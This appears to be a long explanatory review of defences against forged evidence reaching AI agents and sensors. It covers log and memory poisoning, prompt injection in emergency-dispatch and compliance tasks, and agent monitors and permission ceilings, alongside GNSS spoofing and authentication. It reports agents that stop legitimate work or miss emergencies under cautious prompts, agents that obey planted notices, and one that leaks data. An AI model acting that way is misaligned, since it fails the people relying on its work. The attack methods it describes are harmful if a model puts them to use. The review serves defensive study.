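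Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. This is better evidence of real exposure than a simulation, but it does not show that criminals have used the method. Sentry added a content filter in response. Results from Amazon and from Pasquini's team suggest that such a filter will catch some forged reports but miss those that read like ordinary errors.

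Text in logs can also suppress an alarm. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested an AI assistant that sorts security logs, using the small model GPT-4o mini. Intruders control many fields in those logs, such as the usernames they try. When the assistant was given a simple prompt, planted text that assigned it a new role made it dismiss 68% of the malicious entries. The strongest defence cut the average success rate across all attacks from 26.6% to 11.8%. The planted texts were prompt injections because they contained instructions, but an intruder could also put false statements in the same fields.

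Security teams sometimes increase this exposure by setting out decoys, such as fake files, to attract intruders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that intruders who can write to a decoy can expect a defender to read what they write.

### Removing outsiders' words from the logs

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that filters the log before the agent reads it. It removes everything an outsider could have written, without trying to recognise which text is malicious.

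Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attack tool on their own system, with a harmless marker in place of the planted text. Outsiders can write to any log entry that contains the marker. A language model then produces a template for each type of entry, separating the outsider's fields from those the software fills in. When the agent later requests a log, AIOpsShield replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell whether one user or many caused a series of errors. Engineers can still read the original log.

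The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. With these in place, every attack failed. To test whether the defense impaired normal repairs, the researchers gave an agent 12 repair tasks three times each, without any attacks. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be due to chance, although a test this small could also miss a modest loss in performance.

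AIOpsShield fails if the defender overlooks a place where outsiders can write, or if a log has no regular structure for a template to match. It also offers no protection if the attacker reaches the agent another way, such as through a malicious tool. Errors stay in the log, so an outsider can still set off alerts by causing them. The agent might then choose a needless repair, but the outsider could no longer suggest which one.

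The method suits repair work because engineers rarely need a visitor's exact words to find a fault. It would be less useful for security, where the wording of a request is often the evidence of an attack.

### Emergency dispatch and the cost of caution

SentryBench, a benchmark by Yusuf and colleagues, tests agents that handle emergency calls. These agents cannot discard what outsiders write, because outsiders' reports are their main evidence. They can send public alerts, dispatch responders and look up citizens' records, all through simulated tools.

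SentryBench has 190 scenarios in six families, based on real emergency calls and disaster messages. Two families contain no attack. One has 40 urgent emergencies in which the agent must act, and the other has 38 ambiguous reports to which it must not overreact. In the other four families, 38 attacks are meant to suppress the response to a real emergency, 30 to trigger a false public alert, and 24 to make the agent retrieve too many personal records, while 20 corrupt the result of a tool. Many of the attacks include planted orders, so the benchmark tests prompt injection and false claims of authority together.

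Yusuf and colleagues score each agent by its average harm over N scenarios:

H = (1/N) × Σ (C_FN × u + C_FP × o).

Here u is 1 if the agent failed to respond when it should have, and o is 1 if it took a forbidden action. The two costs are those of the threshold formula for acting on an alarm, but they vary between scenarios. An instruction to be more cautious changes the total by

(cost of the extra emergencies missed − cost of the attacks prevented) / N.

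Caution therefore helps only if the attacks it prevents would have done more harm than the emergencies it makes the agent miss.

The team tested three models from 2025 with no defence, with a prompt telling the agent not to act when in doubt, and with a "trust gate". Under each condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran all 190 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 ran 45 each, for a total of 840 episodes.

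| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Urgent cases missed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | None | 2.7% | 37.5% | 0.85 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Caution | 1.8% | 65.0% | 1.33 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Gate | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0.66 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | None | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Caution | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.80 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Gate | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.0% | 62.5% | 1.00 |
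| GPT-5 | Caution | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 | Gate | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.60 |

The cautious prompt reduced the attack success rate by at most 3.7 percentage points and did the most harm on every model. Judging from the percentages, Sonnet 4.5 faced 27 attacks and nine urgent cases, so the prompt would have prevented one attack and made the agent miss five more emergencies. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but the prompt also raised the share of missed emergencies from 37.5% to 65% on Haiku 4.5, which faced 40 urgent cases.

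Even without the cautious prompt, the agents missed many emergencies, and the miss rate depended heavily on the style of the report. Haiku 4.5 failed to act on 18% of urgent cases taken from emergency calls and 83% of those taken from terse disaster reports. Microsoft's content filter, which screened the prompts sent to GPT-5, also blocked some genuine emergencies along with the attacks.

### The gate and the attack it missed

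The trust gate counts how many known signs of manipulation appear in the outside text. If it finds at least one, a person must approve any serious action, such as sending an alert. The agent's prompt also marks outside text and includes a warning not to follow instructions in it. If the text contains no known sign, the gate does nothing, so it cannot cause the agent to miss an emergency reported in such text. Yusuf and colleagues prove this, and that any attack that still succeeds must have evaded the detector.

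In one scenario, labelled C-008, the planted text exploited the agent's trust in authority and used wording that matched none of the known signs. Sonnet 4.5 failed to respond to a real emergency, both with the gate and without any defence. All seven successful attacks in the study suppressed a response in this way, and none triggered a false alert.

The gate would also miss a well-written report of a fire that does not exist, because the text would contain no sign of manipulation, and the agent could then send a fire engine. The proof about missed emergencies covers only clean text. If someone could add a suspicious phrase to a genuine report, the gate would send the report to a person for approval. The benchmark counts that as a safe outcome, but in a busy control room the report might wait in a queue.

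### Forged warnings that stop legitimate work

In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) studied attacks meant only to stop an agent. Xiao planted a notice of an "urgent compliance hold" in material that agents had to read for legitimate tasks, such as sending out an approved report. The notice combined a false claim that the item was under review with an order not to proceed. Xiao wrote in the notice itself that it was unverified and came from an unauthenticated outside source. The official records still showed that the agent could go ahead.

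Xiao used 51 pairs of tasks in about 21 simulated environments and compared the ordinary prompt with one containing an instruction to stop at any sign of risk. The table shows how often an agent completed the clean version of a task but failed the version containing the notice.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |
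| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |

Under the cautious prompt, Gemini went from the hardest model to stop to the easiest. It completed 96% of the clean tasks under both prompts, so it had not simply become worse at the tasks. GPT-5.4's results are less clear because its success on clean tasks fell from 88% to 71% under the cautious prompt.

The caution-first prompt is itself an authority rule that makes a warning grounds for stopping. Anyone who can write in a document the agent reads can trigger it by planting a warning. In one run, DeepSeek noted that the official record showed the file as approved and unrestricted, but followed the planted notice anyway.

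DeepSeek also reacted more to alarming words than to facts. In seven tasks, Xiao described the same genuine legal hold either as a forceful warning or as plain facts about a lawsuit. DeepSeek stopped every time it got the warning and never when it got the plain facts, and in one case it sent the document to all employees. The other two models showed smaller differences that could be due to chance, and the pattern was inconsistent in a second setting, where agents wrote and published documents.

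### Checking the warning against the record

Xiao proposes a protocol called Verify-Before-Abstain as an alternative to caution. If a warning comes only from an unverified source, the agent checks it against the official record, a verification tool or the content itself. The agent stops if the check confirms the risk or if the document actually contains something harmful, such as private medical data. Otherwise it continues. Each record also has a label showing how far the agent can trust its source.

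Xiao tested the protocol on 15 document tasks. He then forged the label so that the false warning appeared to come from an authoritative system. In a further test, he also altered the official record.

| Model | Completed, ordinary prompt | Completed, caution first | Completed, with checking | Stopped, forged label | Stopped, altered record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
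| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% | 20% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% | 7% | 93% |

The forged label made almost no difference, because the agents could compare the warning with the official record. When that record showed the approval had been withdrawn, they nearly always stopped. Xiao counts this as correct behaviour, since the agent's best source now supported the warning, but it means that someone who can alter the record can still stop the work.

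One task out of 15 changes a rate by almost seven percentage points, and most conditions had only one run per task. Results were weaker in the publishing tasks, where checking raised GPT-5.4's completion rate only from 31% to 38% and the forged label raised Gemini's rate of stopping from 25% to 38%. Xiao supplied accurate trust labels himself in the main test, so the study does not show how a real system would produce them.

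Agents that learn to discount warnings might also ignore real ones. Xiao tested this in seven publishing tasks with data that really was confidential. With checking, GPT-5.4 leaked the data in three tasks instead of two, while Gemini leaked it in one instead of four. These numbers are too small to show whether checking makes leaks more or less likely.

### Where a check is possible

In the studies by Pasquini, Yusuf and Xiao, a false diagnosis causes a harmful repair, while a false claim of authority or a false compliance hold prevents a useful action. Telling an agent to be cautious makes the first kind of attack harder but the second easier. A repair agent that refused to act on doubtful logs might avoid the harmful downgrade, but an outsider could then delay the repair of a real breakdown by planting doubtful entries.

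Checking the official record can reduce both errors. Suppose ignoring a genuine compliance hold is 50 times as bad as stopping for a false one, and looking up the record is a twentieth as bad as a wrongful stop. The table gives the average harm per warning, measured in wrongful stops, assuming the record is always right.

| Share of warnings that are genuine | Always stop | Never stop | Check first |
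|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 5.00 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With a check, the owner no longer needs to know what share of the warnings is forged, but a large number of forgeries would still take up time.

How far this helps depends on what else the agent can consult. A compliance agent can look up an approval in a record that outsiders cannot change. A repair agent can often do without the outsider's words. A dispatch agent may have only the caller's report, at least for the first few minutes. It could look for other calls from the same street or have someone call back, but if it waits for confirmation before sending help, crews will sometimes reach a real fire late.

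## Authenticating the sources of evidence

An agent that checks a warning against an official record has to know that it is reading the real record. Authentication can establish this by using cryptography or physics to check that a message came from the source it names and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the message is true. A thermometer with its own signing key will sign a reading of 90°C whether the room is on fire or someone is holding a lighter under the sensor.

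The simplest cryptographic check uses a tag, a short code that the sender computes from the message m and a secret key k:

tag = MAC(k, m).

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. Changing the message makes the original tag wrong, and nobody can compute the correct tag without the key.

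An authentication tag computed with a secret key works well between two parties who share the key, but not for a broadcast, because every receiver would need the key and any owner of a receiver could then forge messages. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a private key to sign and a public one to check, but signatures are long, and old radio formats often have little room for them. Galileo, the European counterpart of GPS, had only 40 unused bits every two seconds, so its designers used tags instead and published each key after it had expired.

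### A chain of three keys

Galileo sends its navigation data, which include the satellites' orbits and clock corrections, in blocks of 30 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, describe the schedule. The tag for each block of data follows in the next block, and the key that made the tag follows in the one after that. With three keys, K₁ to K₃, the schedule looks like this:

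| Block | Data | Tag | Key published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D₁ | | |
| 2 | D₂ | for D₁, using K₁ | |
| 3 | D₃ | for D₂, using K₂ | K₁ |
| 4 | | for D₃, using K₃ | K₂ |
| 5 | | | K₃ |

A receiver stores D₁ and its tag, then checks the tag when K₁ arrives, about a minute after the data. A forger who wants to replace D₁ needs a matching tag during block 2, when K₁ is still secret. Guessing a 40-bit tag succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Once K₁ is public, anyone can use it to make valid tags, but by then receivers no longer accept new tags that use it.

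The receiver also has to know that K₁ came from Galileo. The operator creates the keys in reverse order, starting from a random secret and applying a one-way function H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

K₂ = H(K₃), K₁ = H(K₂), K₀ = H(K₁).

The operator then digitally signs K₀, the root of the chain. As a toy example, let H square a number and keep the last two digits. If K₃ is 37, then K₂ is 69 (from 1,369), K₁ is 61 (from 4,761) and K₀ is 21 (from 3,721). A receiver that has checked the signature on 21 can accept 61 as soon as it arrives, because squaring 61 gives a number ending in 21. If the receiver misses K₂ in a tunnel, it can still check K₃ by applying H twice, which turns 37 into 69 and then 61. A forger who knows 61 has to reverse H to find the next key. With two-digit keys the forger could try all hundred possibilities, so real keys are much longer.

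One signature can authenticate a long series of keys, which suits a channel with so little bandwidth. All the satellites share the same key chain, and a satellite can also send tags for its neighbours' data. This lets receivers authenticate data from satellites that are not transmitting tags themselves.

### Why the receiver needs a clock

The scheme fails if a receiver can't tell that a key has expired. Before it trusts a tag, the receiver compares the time in the signal with its own clock:

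|signal time − receiver's time| < B.

The limit B depends on how long each key stays secret and is at most 15 seconds. If a receiver's clock is several minutes slow, a forger could take a key that Galileo published a few minutes ago and use it to tag false data. The forger could then send both with a matching old time, and they would pass every check.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this attack by first falsifying the receiver's clock, which is possible because some receivers set their time from an unprotected internet service. They could then make the receiver report any position they chose. They used a software receiver for this test because the commercial one did not recognise signals from their simulator. A reliable clock would have defeated the attack, but many devices use satellite navigation because they lack one. For receivers with poor clocks, Galileo also sends tags whose keys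 stay secret for longer, so these receivers must wait longer to check them.

### Coverage and uptake

Galileo's authentication service became operational on 24 July 2025 and was the first of its kind from any satellite navigation system, according to Navipedia's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2026). It is free and available worldwide. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires tags for at least four satellites, the number needed for a position, to reach any location within 30 seconds, 95% of the time.

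A receiver that holds the necessary keys should get its first authenticated position within 130 seconds in 95% of cases. One with no keys and no internet connection may wait up to six hours, because the satellites broadcast the public key only at that interval.

The largest group of users so far is required to use the service. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has had to carry a tachograph (the device that records driving hours) with Galileo authentication. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also reports a chip for wearables and asset trackers, a timing receiver for critical infrastructure, and a Romanian requirement for authenticated positions on new patrol vessels.

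These devices mostly record or report. The service definition excludes any use where a failure could injure someone, unless a certified system supplements the service. Airliners therefore can't rely on the service alone for their terrain warnings, which GPS spoofing can set off. According to Navipedia, civil aviation standards that include Galileo's authentication are expected to apply by 2028.

### Genuine signals from the wrong place

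Galileo's authentication tags protect the data on satellites' positions but not the travel times of their signals. An attacker can therefore rebroadcast genuine signals from another place, a form of replay called meaconing. The rebroadcast data, tags and keys are all authentic, so signed data would not have prevented the terrain alerts caused by accidental rebroadcasting in Germany in 2010.

The clock check doesn't stop a quick relay either. A relay that delays every signal by one millisecond uses only 1/15,000 of a 15-second tolerance, and the receiver treats the delay as error in its own clock. Wang and colleagues replayed live signals to a commercial Septentrio receiver, which accepted them as authentic. The attack worked both when the receiver was starting up and when it was already following the real satellites. In the latter case, the receiver briefly lost its signals, as it might in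 a tunnel, and resumed authentication when the replayed ones arrived.

Signed data still make spoofing harder. An attacker can no longer prepare a convincing broadcast in advance, because nobody outside Galileo can predict the tags and keys. The attacker has to repeat these bits after the satellites send them, and Navipedia notes that a suitably designed receiver can use this to detect some replays.

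Galileo's next service will encrypt the ranging signal, which receivers use to measure travel time. On 16 September 2026, receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to calculate a position for the first time, during a two-hour test with five satellites. Validation of the service is due in 2027. Encryption prevents an attacker from forging the signal, but the attacker can still relay a real one without decrypting it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* therefore overstates the protection when it quotes the agency's head of Galileo engineering as saying that users of both services will know they can trust the position on their device. ESA's narrower claim, that the two services will detect "a wide range of spoofing attacks", is more accurate.

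### GPS has a plan but no date

Civil GPS signals still carry no authentication. The leading proposal, Chimera, would protect the ranging signal and the data together. To protect the ranging signal, the satellite would make small changes to its ranging code at positions determined by a secret key (Cole and Shah, 2026, *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*). The receiver would record the incoming signal, get the key later and check whether the changes are where they should be. A forger who does not yet know the key cannot put the changes in the right places.

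The satellites would supply keys every few minutes, while receivers with an internet connection could get them every few seconds. The difference matters for a moving vehicle. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute. *GPS Spoofing Resilience via NMA/Watermarks Authentication and IMU Prediction* (Esswein and Psiaki, 2026) proposes using motion sensors to keep the vehicle's position estimate up to date while it waits for keys, so that it relies only on GPS measurements it has already authenticated.

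Chimera is one of the experiments on NTS-3, a US military test satellite launched in August 2025, but an adapted version for GPS itself is only a proposal. The slides *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026) describe two tracks at the US Department of Transportation. One would add authentication to the newer civil signals, which requires work on satellites and ground stations. The other would authenticate the existing data through a separate channel, without changes to the satellites. The slides give no start date for either track, and the FAA (2026) described its own work that April as helping to develop a technical approach and a plan. Galileo's operators also intend to broadcast authentication for GPS data, and may do so before GPS does.

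### Checks that rely on physics

Cryptographic authentication is only as secure as the mathematics behind it. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, to which both companies plan to move their systems by mid-2027. They named no algorithms, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the weaknesses affect Galileo or any other particular system.

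Lidar, radar and sonar sensors can authenticate an echo without cryptography by varying the signal they send out in ways an outsider can't predict. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues proposed a simple version in 2015, in which the sensor stays silent at random moments. A pulse that was never sent can't produce an echo, so anything the sensor receives then must come from another source.

Suppose the sensor skips one pulse in 20 at random, and a spoofer sends a false echo for every pulse it expects. The chance that the spoofer gets through 100 pulses without answering a skipped one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A lidar sends that many pulses in a fraction of a second. The interval between a lidar's paired pulses, described earlier, is a similar challenge, because a false echo has to match it.

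A spoofer could wait for each pulse and reply only when one arrives, but it would have to react before the sensor detected anything wrong. In 2016, Hocheol Shin and colleagues showed that an attacker can do this by sampling the signal faster than the sensor does. Stray light from other vehicles also reaches the sensor while it is silent, so a car that treated every unexpected pulse as an attack would raise many false alarms.

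Waiting for the pulse also costs the spoofer time, and distance bounding turns that delay into a proof. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the other device has to send back an answer that depends on it. If the answer takes a time Δt to arrive, and the device needs at least a time p to produce it, the device can be no further away than

d = c × (Δt − p) / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A distant device can pretend to be further away by answering late, but it cannot pretend to be closer, because nothing travels faster than light. It could try to answer before the challenge arrives, but then it has to guess. If each challenge is a single random bit, it will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

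A thief can unlock a keyless car by relaying radio messages between the car and a key inside the house. Encryption does not prevent this because the messages are genuine, but the car can detect the relay by measuring the extra travel time. The timing has to be very precise, since an error of one nanosecond in the round-trip time changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

The collision avoidance system on airliners sends queries without an unpredictable challenge, so a forger can answer early and make a false aircraft appear closer than the forger's transmitter. Ending each query with an unpredictable bit would prevent this, but every aircraft would need new equipment. A forger could still create a false aircraft at the transmitter's distance or farther away, which is dangerous when an airliner is about to fly over the transmitter.

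Satellite navigation can't use distance bounding because the receiver can't send a challenge to a satellite and time the reply. This makes replayed signals much harder to rule out than in keyless car entry.

### The driver with a valid certificate

Some cars can broadcast their position, speed and braking to nearby vehicles several times a second. A following car could react to an emergency stop that its own sensors can't detect, such as one hidden behind a truck. The standards require each message to carry a digital signature and a certificate, to keep outsiders from faking messages from cars that don't exist. The certificate shows that a recognised authority issued the signing key to a genuine vehicle.

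The certificate doesn't show that the vehicle's reported position is correct. Someone who tampers with the software in their own car, or takes the radio unit out of a scrapped one, can sign false messages with a valid key. In 2018 Qi Alfred Chen and colleagues simulated this attack on an experimental American system that adjusts traffic lights according to cars' messages. In the simulation, false data from a single car could make the system cause severe congestion.

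Privacy protections make such insiders harder to deal with. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could follow it around a city, so vehicles change certificates regularly and may hold several that are valid at the same time. A dishonest owner could use these to imitate several cars at once. The number of vehicles reporting an obstacle is then poor evidence that it exists, just as four instruments that share one GPS signal shouldn't be counted as four independent sources.

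The authorities can revoke an insider's certificates, but only after somebody notices the false messages. Receiving cars can help by comparing a message with their own radar or camera data, but this works only for cars in plain view, not for a car behind a truck, where the messages would have been most useful.

### Three gaps in a signed alert

AI agents receive signed messages too. Suppose a monitoring service sends alerts to an agent that repairs servers, and the two share a secret key. The service uses the key to add a tag to each alert, and the agent ignores any alert without a valid tag. This would stop an outsider who makes up an alert, as in the attacks on Sentry's error reports, but it leaves three gaps.

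The first gap is replay. On Monday the service sends a genuine alert that a disk is full, and the agent deletes old files. On Thursday an attacker who copied the alert sends it again. The tag is still valid, so the agent deletes more files. The service can prevent this by adding the time and a number it never reuses to each message before tagging it, as long as the agent remembers which numbers it has accepted.

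A compromised source is harder to detect because an attacker who takes over the monitoring server can send any alert with a valid tag, the correct time and a fresh number. The agent's owner can revoke the key after discovering the break-in, but until then only a separate source, such as a direct reading of the disk's free space, can contradict the alert.

An attacker can still plant false evidence without copying a message or breaking into the server. The server accurately records whatever a stranger types into a login form, so if the stranger types a false diagnosis, the tag correctly shows that the record is genuine and unaltered. The agent also needs information about who wrote each field, as in the defence that replaces visitors' words in a log with neutral labels. A tag on the whole record may even do harm if it leads the agent to treat everything inside as verified.

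Requests that an agent sends have similar weaknesses. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, point out that proving an agent's identity does not prove that it may take a particular action. They propose a proof that covers the agent, the exact request, the circumstances, the version of the policy that permits the request, a time and a single-use number. Without the link to the exact request, an attacker could reuse a proof for a harmless action to authorise a harmful one. Their prototype implements only part of this and does not yet cover the circumstances. It also does not establish that the action the agent carries out is the one the proof authorises.

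### Receipts for an agent's own memory

Many agents keep notes between tasks to avoid repeating work. An agent that imports patient records into a hospital database might note that it has already validated records from a certain clinic, and skip the check next time. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) shows how to exploit this by planting notes about checks that never took place.

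The attacker can write to the agent's memory, for example through a compromised plugin, but can't change its code or instructions. The false notes look like the agent's own and contain no orders. Later notes cite earlier ones as precedent, which makes the false history look well established and defeats defences that search for unusual entries. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time against agents without a defence. The forged notes also named the agent as their source and carried a label marking them as verified, so they passed a check of those labels.

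Karamchandani and colleagues proposed a filter, SENTINEL, that looks for suspicious features such as certain phrases and claims about large numbers of earlier runs. It cut the attack success rate to as low as 0%. But Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, found that rewording the notes in plain English was enough to evade it. They proposed keeping a separate list of receipts for the safety steps the agent has actually carried out. The table shows how often reworded notes made an agent skip a safety step, in 300 trials per model and defence.

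| Model | No defence | SENTINEL | Receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 44% | 0% |

Only the program that carries out the agent's actions can write a receipt, and it does so when a safety step runs. Each receipt contains the action a, its subject x (such as the clinic), a step number s and the tag of the previous receipt:

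tagᵢ = MAC(k, aᵢ, xᵢ, sᵢ, tagᵢ₋₁).

The language model never sees the key k. Because each tag depends on the one before it, altering an old receipt breaks the chain from that point on. When the agent tries to skip a check that its notes list as done, the program verifies the chain and looks for a receipt with the same action and subject. If it finds none, it runs the check.

Signing the notes would not have helped, because the compromised plugin has permission to write them and its forgeries would carry valid signatures. The receipts avoid this by storing the evidence where the plugin can't write. Ignoring the notes and running every check every time is simpler and just as safe, so receipts are worth the trouble only where a check is slow, expensive or annoying, such as asking a user to confirm a purchase again.

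The two teams disagree about how often SENTINEL blocks legitimate work. Karamchandani and colleagues found no false alarms in 326 harmless records, but in Rahman and Kim's tests, their reconstruction of the filter blocked 33–50% of legitimate operations. Those tests included genuine notes worded much like forgeries, which probably explains much of the difference. The receipts blocked no legitimate operation that had a matching receipt.

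Rahman and Kim also conclude that more capable models are easier to deceive in this way, because they better understand what a subtle note implies. Three models, all old by late 2026, are weak evidence for a trend. In the tests with notes on a suspect's disk, however, larger models were harder to mislead.

Receipts protect only the steps that a developer has listed in advance. As Rahman and Kim state it, the rule for accepting a receipt also sets no age limit. If the agent validated a clinic's records in March, the receipt could justify skipping the check in June, after the clinic's system had been compromised. A developer could prevent this by tying each receipt to a particular batch of records. Even then, the receipt would prove only that the check ran. A check that compares the batch with a falsified reference will still run, but it will give the wrong answer.

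## Limiting what evidence can authorise

Some forged evidence will pass every check, including authentication. Owners therefore also need to work out how much harm a machine could do by acting on it, and limit that harm in advance.

### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

An authority ceiling is a fixed limit on what a machine may do, regardless of the evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea for AI agents that acquire new tools, memories and tasks while in use. The owner sets the ceiling when granting the agent its powers. A monitor outside the agent's control can widen those powers up to the ceiling when specified evidence arrives, and can narrow them at any time.

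Suppose a company lets a coding agent edit files from the start and publish to a test site once its tests pass, but requires a new grant from the owner before the agent can publish to the live site. Someone who forges a perfect test record can make the agent publish to the test site too early, but no test record can give it access to the live site.

If B is the set of effects under the ceiling, the monitor sets the agent's powers at time t to

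P_t = proposed powers ∩ B,

where ∩ keeps only what both sets contain. The monitor then allows an action only if the effects it requests lie within P_t, which gives

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P_t ⊆ B,

where ⊆ means "lies within". The argument never assumes that the evidence is true, so the worst case is B even if all of it is forged.

This approach assumes that the monitor controls every action and knows everything each action can do. Zhang and Zhang give an example in which this assumption fails. An agent's software loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and a test program starts sending its output to an outside server. The monitor approves the program as a local test, and data leaves the company.

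Some guidance on AI agents recommends giving them more autonomy as they build up a good record. Zhang and Zhang accept this below a ceiling, but object to letting a good record remove the last limit. An agent under an attacker's influence may produce the record itself, for instance by writing easy tests, so the owner should assume that it can reach the highest level of autonomy. To keep a dangerous power out of reach, the owner has to require something the agent cannot produce, such as another person's signature. Zhang and Zhang also suggest letting unused powers lapse, which reduces the harm from accidents but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the powers back in the same way.

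The ceiling limits each effect separately, so an agent can still chain permitted actions, as Zhang and Zhang acknowledge. A company might allow an agent to read a confidential file and to send messages, but an agent that does both can leak the file. Changes to the agent can combine in the same way. Adding a software package and then editing a settings file might open a network connection that neither change would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this "compositional drift" and consider it the main open problem of their model. If an agent may run any program, no method can work out exactly what its permitted actions could achieve together. A monitor that tries to work this out in advance has to overestimate, so it will block some legitimate work.

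A ceiling does not stop an attacker from suppressing triggers either. The monitor can narrow an agent's powers without any evidence, so forged signs of trouble could leave the agent powerless when its owner needs it. To prevent this, the owner would also need a floor, such as a guarantee that a car can always brake. Zhang and Zhang have not tested their model in experiments, and they offer no general method for choosing the ceiling.

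### Keeping outsiders' text away from decisions

An owner can also restrict which data may influence an agent's choice of action. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. One plans the work and never reads outsiders' text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. In CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the first model writes its plan as a program.

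Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the electrician's latest invoice if it is under £500. The planning model has only this request to work from, and writes a program with these steps:

1. Find the latest email from the electrician.
2. Have the reading model extract the amount and the account number.
3. If the amount is under £500, pay it into that account.

A hidden order in the email to forward the user's inbox has no effect, because the program has no such step. The hidden text could still change the account number, so CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks these records before it runs a tool. The owner could add a rule that account numbers must come from the company's own list of suppliers.

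*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design that lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and treats a result as trusted only if all its inputs were trusted. It hides untrusted data from the planning model and refuses consequential tool calls if untrusted data could have influenced the choice.

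The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. Applying the same rules to the ordinary agent also stopped every attack, but made it fail many more tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
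|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on teams of agents built from five models. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, although stronger attacks might have succeeded.

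The few attacks that still worked exploited messages between agents. In one demonstration, an agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that also contained a planted instruction. A second agent passed on a summary, and a third treated the whole message as instructions and emailed the details to an outsider. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents pass outside data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded.

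Other tests also found that CaMeL provided strong security, though its drawbacks varied. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. *CapLite* (2026) presents a lighter design for small models. Across 15 models, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CaMeL and none against CapLite, which completed as many tasks with less than a fifth of the text processing. Some of CaMeL's overhead therefore seems to come from its particular design. But *AgentDyn* (2026) found that defences that had done well on AgentDojo with GPT-4o lost much more performance when the tasks were less predictable.

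*FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) enforces a different kind of rule, such as "do not commit code before running the tests". A language model translates the owner's written rules into a formal structure. A logic solver then checks each proposed action against that structure, usually in about a millisecond. In 801 test cases, FAVA blocked 98.9% of the forbidden actions and allowed 57.7% of the legitimate ones.

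These averages combine very different results. On the two smaller test sets, FAVA allowed all 91 legitimate actions, but on the two larger ones it blocked 69 of 72. Blocking every action would have been correct in 84.4% of cases on one of the larger sets, the same as FAVA, and in 92.6% on the other, compared with 90.8% for FAVA. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the translation step and say that FAVA is designed to block unclear cases.

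### A false value in a legitimate field

FAVA's rule about tests has the form

commit allowed ⇒ "tests passed" observed earlier.

If someone forges the test result, the solver will correctly conclude that the rule permits the commit. The agent that pays the electrician has the same weakness. A forged invoice for £480 contains no instruction and fits the expected format, so the program pays it as planned.

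Costa and colleagues accept a version of this risk. In their example, a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email contains a meeting request. The planning model receives only a yes or a no, which is too little to carry an instruction, but the agent still creates the event if the "yes" is false.

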